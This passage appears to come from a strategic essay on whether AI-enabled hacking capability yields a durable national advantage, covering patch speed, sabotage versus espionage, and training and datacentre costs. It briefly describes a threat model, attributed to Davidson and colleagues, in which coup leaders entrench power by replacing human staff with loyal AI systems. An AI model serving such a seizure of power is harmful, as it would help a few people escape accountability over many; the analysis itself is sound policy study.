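In this case premise 3 fails for sabotage and mostly holds for espionage. The holder could still cause a large shock on the first day, when every exploit is new to defenders, but would find it hard to repeat. However, no country patches everything within a day. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, Schneier and Raghavan (2026) point to old, networked banking and airline systems, and think there may be a few years of constant hacks before continuous patching is normal. A country that installs every update immediately also has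 less time to notice a malicious one, like those SolarWinds sent out.

### What would make an advantage last

One way to make a temporary advantage last is to use it to get something the rival can't take back, such as a signed treaty, a stolen design or control of a government. A coup is the extreme case. Davidson and colleagues argue that its leaders could stay in power indefinitely by replacing the people they depend on with loyal AI systems. That would require putting AI throughout the army and the civil service, so even if hacking let them seize power without broad adoption, they would need it to keep power this way.

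The other way is to stay ahead by finding new vulnerabilities as fast as defenders fix the old ones. This requires a better model every few months. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest training run would cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027, and say that datacentres could cost hundreds of billions. A rich government could pay for a training run out of its defence budget, but would find it much harder to pay for the datacentres as well. At present, developers' customers and investors pay most of these costs, and the investors expect to make their money back from businesses using AI for ordinary work.

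So a holder that wants to stay ahead for ten years depends on broad adoption, although it may not have to be at home. An American developer can earn money from customers in Germany or Japan. A government that downloads an open-weight model avoids most of the cost but gives up the lead, because everyone else can download the same model.
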